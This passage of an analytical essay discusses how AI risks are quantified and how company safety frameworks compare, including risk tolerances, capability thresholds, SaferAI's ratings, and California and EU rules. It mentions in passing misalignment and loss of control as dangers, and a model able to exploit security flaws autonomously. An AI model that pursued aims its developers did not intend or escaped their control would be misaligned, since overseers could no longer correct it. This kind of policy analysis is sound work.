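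SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simple one that follows a single attack from start to finish. The Berkeley group wants larger networks that include defences, attackers' behaviour and several kinds of evidence. Analysts could then work backward from a bad outcome to its most likely causes, or test which defence would reduce the risk most.

The extra detail requires more numbers. A condition that depends on ten others, each either true or false, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network and suggest starting with small ones for narrow questions.

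SaferAI's simpler structure avoids many of these estimates by leaving out connections, such as how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. According to the workshop paper, most current risk models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that helps with one step of an attack will probably help with others. Suppose harm is the product of two factors, and AI is equally likely to triple each factor or leave it unchanged. On average, harm rises fourfold if the factors are independent and fivefold if they always move together. This resembles common-cause failure in a reactor, except that the shared cause makes several parts of an attack succeed at once.

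### Estimating biological risk

Biological attacks are harder to quantify because there are few past cases. Luca Righetti of GovAI has tried to connect AI's effect on people's laboratory skills to the risk of an epidemic. According to Murray and colleagues, he assumed in a 2025 analysis that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimated how much this would increase the probability of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic.

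This starting point has an advantage over a benchmark score because researchers can measure people's performance with and without AI. They still have to guess how many people would want to cause an epidemic and how many would succeed outside a laboratory study. The lack of recent attacks sets only a loose upper limit on the baseline. Thirty years without an attack would rule out only rates above about 10% a year, at 95% confidence.

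### The case against using the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Human extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

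The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A good track record is little evidence of skill at judging very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

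They argue that such a weak basis matters more when a government uses the estimate to restrict what people may do, because the government owes those people a justification they can examine. They do accept forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects, and say that even extinction forecasts may help companies make their own decisions.

Their argument applies only partly to SaferAI's work. Ransomware has thousands of past cases, which provide evidence for the baseline. But no past case shows what criminals would do with an AI model that nobody has built, so the estimates for future models depend on judgement. Loss of control doesn't even have a baseline, so the argument applies there almost in full.

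Policy decisions still depend on a judgement about risk when nobody puts a number on it. A government that leaves AI development alone, for example, is assuming something about the risk. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing even uncertain figures helps experts find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one expects twice as many attacks and the other a hundred times as many.

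### Checking the estimates against events

Analysts can also correct a numerical estimate when it turns out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if their method predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, they would have good reason to review it. In one of their ransomware scenarios, they predict that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal data. The increase would be large enough for security companies to notice, so the prediction can be tested.

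Even this test could be hard to interpret. Better defences might keep attacks from increasing, or attacks might increase for reasons unrelated to AI. Back-testing, which means comparing a model's results with what has already happened, has similar problems. According to the workshop paper, sources differ widely on how much damage attacks caused, and incident records often don't show whether the attackers used AI. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, it also becomes harder to find out how many attacks they would have managed without it.

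Controlled studies can test parts of a risk calculation. Researchers can give some novice hackers an AI model, leave others without one, and compare the difference between the groups with the risk model's prediction. SaferAI hopes to publish such predictions before the studies begin, so that it can't adjust them afterwards. But researchers can learn little about state espionage from a study of novices, and they can't test an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

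Participants in the workshop favoured building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two risk models might give different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of three safeguards by how much harm each would prevent. A company could act on that ranking without knowing which damage estimate was right, but it couldn't use the ranking to decide whether the remaining risk was low enough to release the AI model.

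## Should numerical risk tolerances replace capability thresholds in company safety policies?

A company that releases an AI model accepts some risk of harm, but company safety policies rarely state how much. After Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in 2023, Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, argued that it skipped the first step of ordinary risk management, which is to state a risk tolerance so that others can check whether the company stays within it. Anthropic's policy listed dangerous abilities and described some outcomes as "unlikely". Campos objected that "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and that nobody can hold a company to a word that vague.

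Campos found the same problem in capability thresholds. One proposed threshold for biological weapons was a model's ability to make most people with a life-sciences degree as effective as specialists with PhDs. He asked why "most" was the right cut-off and whether it would be fine if the model could do this for a tenth of them, questions that cannot be answered without a stated risk tolerance.

Campos also complained that the policies had no systematic way to look for risks they didn't already list. He attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company proceed with a dangerous model because it thinks less careful competitors are a bigger danger. He pointed out that every company believes it is one of the good ones. He wanted an independent group of forecasters and risk experts to estimate, for example, the yearly chance that a particular state would steal a dangerous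 model, and to publish its methods and results.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop the idea of these policies, defended them the same year. He thought that concrete triggers made a pause more likely, gave outsiders something to criticise and would make regulation easier to write. He estimated that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but accepted that the remaining risk might still be too high to call "responsible". He put the chance that Anthropic's trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. This is the kind of estimate Campos wanted from companies, and it still allows a chance of several percent that the trigger would come too late.

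Much of their disagreement was about how governments would react. Campos feared that companies would lobby for weak versions of the policies and that lawmakers wouldn't notice the gaps. Since then, California and the European Union have built rules around company frameworks, as Christiano had hoped, but both let companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

### From a tolerance to a pause

SaferAI later worked out how a policy based on a tolerance could work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a limit on the yearly probability of some harm. Developers can't observe that probability, so they translate it into pairs of things they can measure. Each pair consists of a key risk indicator, usually a test score, and a key control indicator, which stands in for the strength of the safeguards. Once a model reaches a given score, the safeguards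 must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the company must pause development until they do.

In the paper's fictional example, the company aims to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. To do so, it requires "security level 3", on a scale of how hard a model is to steal, for a model that scores 60% on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company wants to keep the chance of a given level of damage below 1% a year. If theft of the model is the only route to harm, and thieves would have a 20% chance of causing that damage, the chance of theft must stay below 5% a year, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If a better model raises the 20% to 50%, the chance of theft must fall below 2%. A policy with only capability thresholds specifies the danger and the safeguard but not the tolerated risk, so nobody can check whether the safeguard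 is strong enough.

But if the true chance of damage after a theft is 60%, the company is running a 3% risk while both of its indicators show compliance. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to probabilities of harm is still difficult. A real company would also need other pairs of indicators, because protection against theft does not stop customers from misusing the model. The paper treats the tolerance as a budget to divide among such risks. A company that wants a model to program well might allot more of it to cyberattacks and less to other dangers.

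### Letting estimates inform the decision

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a proposal from GovAI, gives numerical tolerances a smaller role. It describes two ways to use a tolerance, which it calls a risk threshold. A company can use it directly, by estimating a model's risk and adding safeguards if the estimate is too high. Or the company can use it indirectly, by working out in advance which abilities would push the risk above the tolerance and making those its capability thresholds. The paper puts more weight on the indirect use, because testers can measure abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. The indirect use also gives the company a reason for setting a capability threshold at one level rather than another, which Campos had found missing.

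A common tolerance would also make different dangers comparable. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept a 1-in-100 chance of a thousand deaths from cyberattacks but only a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same number from biological weapons.

In both uses, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them. If an estimate exceeds the tolerance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if the capability is very useful or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. As estimates improve, companies could rely on them more.

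This suits the current evidence better than an automatic pause, because two estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of ten, which could put one well below a 1% limit and the other well above it. But a company that is free to set aside estimates it distrusts may dismiss the ones it finds inconvenient. Mandatory notification would make such dismissals harder to hide.

Companies also have to decide whether a tolerance covers a single danger or several combined. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the same in total. An AI company that accepted a 1% risk from each of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would be accepting about 3% overall.

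For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit how much AI increases the risk, which requires a baseline for comparison. If each company compares its new model with what competitors already offer, each may find that its model adds very little risk, even as the total keeps rising.

### The argument that honest numbers would stop development

Some critics expect a proper risk estimate to rule out current AI development altogether. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) reviewed five companies' policies and found that no company stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or planned to calculate the risk that remained. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, but doesn't speak for the whole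 organisation.

Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the chance that it fails to foresee a dangerous ability, that its tests miss one, or that its safeguards prove inadequate. Anthropic's policy at the time made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because the company didn't think it understood the danger well enough. They reply that companies should still include poorly understood risks, but with more uncertain estimates. They also criticise Anthropic for dropping an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

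They suspect that an honest total would be unacceptable even after counting the benefits of AI, and that companies avoid calculating one for this reason. But the essay gives no total either. It relies on the view that anyone who builds superintelligence with today's knowledge will most likely cause a disaster, so readers who doubt this have no calculation to check. The demand for published estimates is easier to defend, because a company that thinks its risks are low should be able to explain why.

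A published risk estimate with a very wide range wouldn't settle whether a company should proceed. If a company put its risk somewhere between 0.01% and 20%, optimists and pessimists could use the same estimate to argue for opposite decisions. Someone would still have to decide how much evidence the company needs before it may proceed.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI has rated company policies since October 2024. Its first ratings drew on everything the companies had published, including research papers. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

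*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026), a SaferAI study, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. It counted only the frameworks themselves, because a research paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped. Firm commitments scored higher than promises to "consider" something.

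Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere for each criterion would score 51%. It would score 75% on governance but no more than 30% on risk analysis. Companies could therefore improve their oversight a great deal by copying each other, but they have no good example of a risk tolerance to copy.

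Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance, though some specified how much harm they wanted to prevent. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two can't be compared without probabilities, even though xAI's figures look stricter. A company that accepts a 10% chance of losing $1 billion is accepting a larger average loss than one that accepts a 0.01% chance of losing $100 billion.

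The companies were similarly vague about safeguards. None set a measurable target for preventing misuse, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The idea behind the white knight clause also remained. Under the policy SaferAI assessed, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection, and OpenAI had a similar provision.

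The percentages should be treated with some caution. SaferAI derived its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so a low score partly means that a company has not adopted the approach SaferAI recommends. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, a role disclosed in the study. Reasonable assessors could also disagree about how far an ambiguous sentence meets a criterion. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others can check them.

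The ratings also measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does. A company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a report on the model, despite having committed to share test results. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. The finding that no company sets a maximum probability of harm is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check it by reading the policies.

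### What laws and current policies require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material".

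The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires more. Signatories must model how severe risks could lead to harm, estimate the probability and severity of that harm, and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must take measures to reduce it before going ahead. However, the estimates may be qualitative, the acceptance criteria can be based on a model's capabilities, and the Code sets no numerical limit that applies to every company.

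In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Its older Preparedness Framework, based on capability thresholds, remained the foundation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model at this level.

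OpenAI had begun to respond before it was sure of the risk. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as signs of growing risk. It also described how new safeguards were affecting the pace of development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

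This episode is evidence that capability thresholds can lead a company to adopt costly safeguards without anyone first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. But the company cannot tell from a threshold whether spending the same money elsewhere would have prevented more harm.

Later that September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which set out evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. A safety case doesn't have to include a numerical tolerance,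 so a company could adopt the practice without stating how much risk it accepts.

The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed links safeguards to "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The company declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend, because it considered those levels exploratory. Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy in February 2026, so the 34% from SaferAI's assessment applies to an earlier version.

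### Who makes the estimate, and who sets the limit

A numerical tolerance gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a company can release a model only when its estimated risk is below 1%, everyone working on the release has a reason to favor an estimate of 0.9%. Koessler and colleagues share this concern because uncertain estimates leave room for bias, and a precise figure can make a biased judgement look objective. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of a risk, so that the person estimating how likely terrorists are to obtain a biological agent doesn't also estimate how likely they are to release it.

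Splitting the work among assessors makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share, and the errors it causes multiply together. Assessors therefore need to be independent of the company as well as of each other.

Capability thresholds are open to manipulation too. A company can choose easy tests, make little effort to bring out a model's abilities, or rewrite the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. This risk is a reason for outside checks on both kinds of policy, though outsiders can reproduce test results more easily than a chain of expert judgements.

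The other objection is that a company has no right to decide how much danger the public must accept. Campos and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues largely agree, and would prefer regulators to set the limit. But they reply that companies already make this choice whenever they release a model, and that stating the tolerance would let the public see and dispute it. Until regulators set a limit, Campos and colleagues want companies to consult them and the public. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that companies had sought such guidance.

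Regulators would have no obvious number to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators would also have to weigh the benefits, and existing methods for doing so may not suit AI. Shipping regulators, for instance, used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit justifies a given risk, but a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

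Even so, regulators can limit the combined risk from all companies, which individual companies cannot do. Every company could stay within its own tolerance while the public faced a much higher total risk that nobody had chosen. For example, if ten companies each kept to a 1% yearly risk of causing a particular disaster, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such disaster would be nearly 10% a year.
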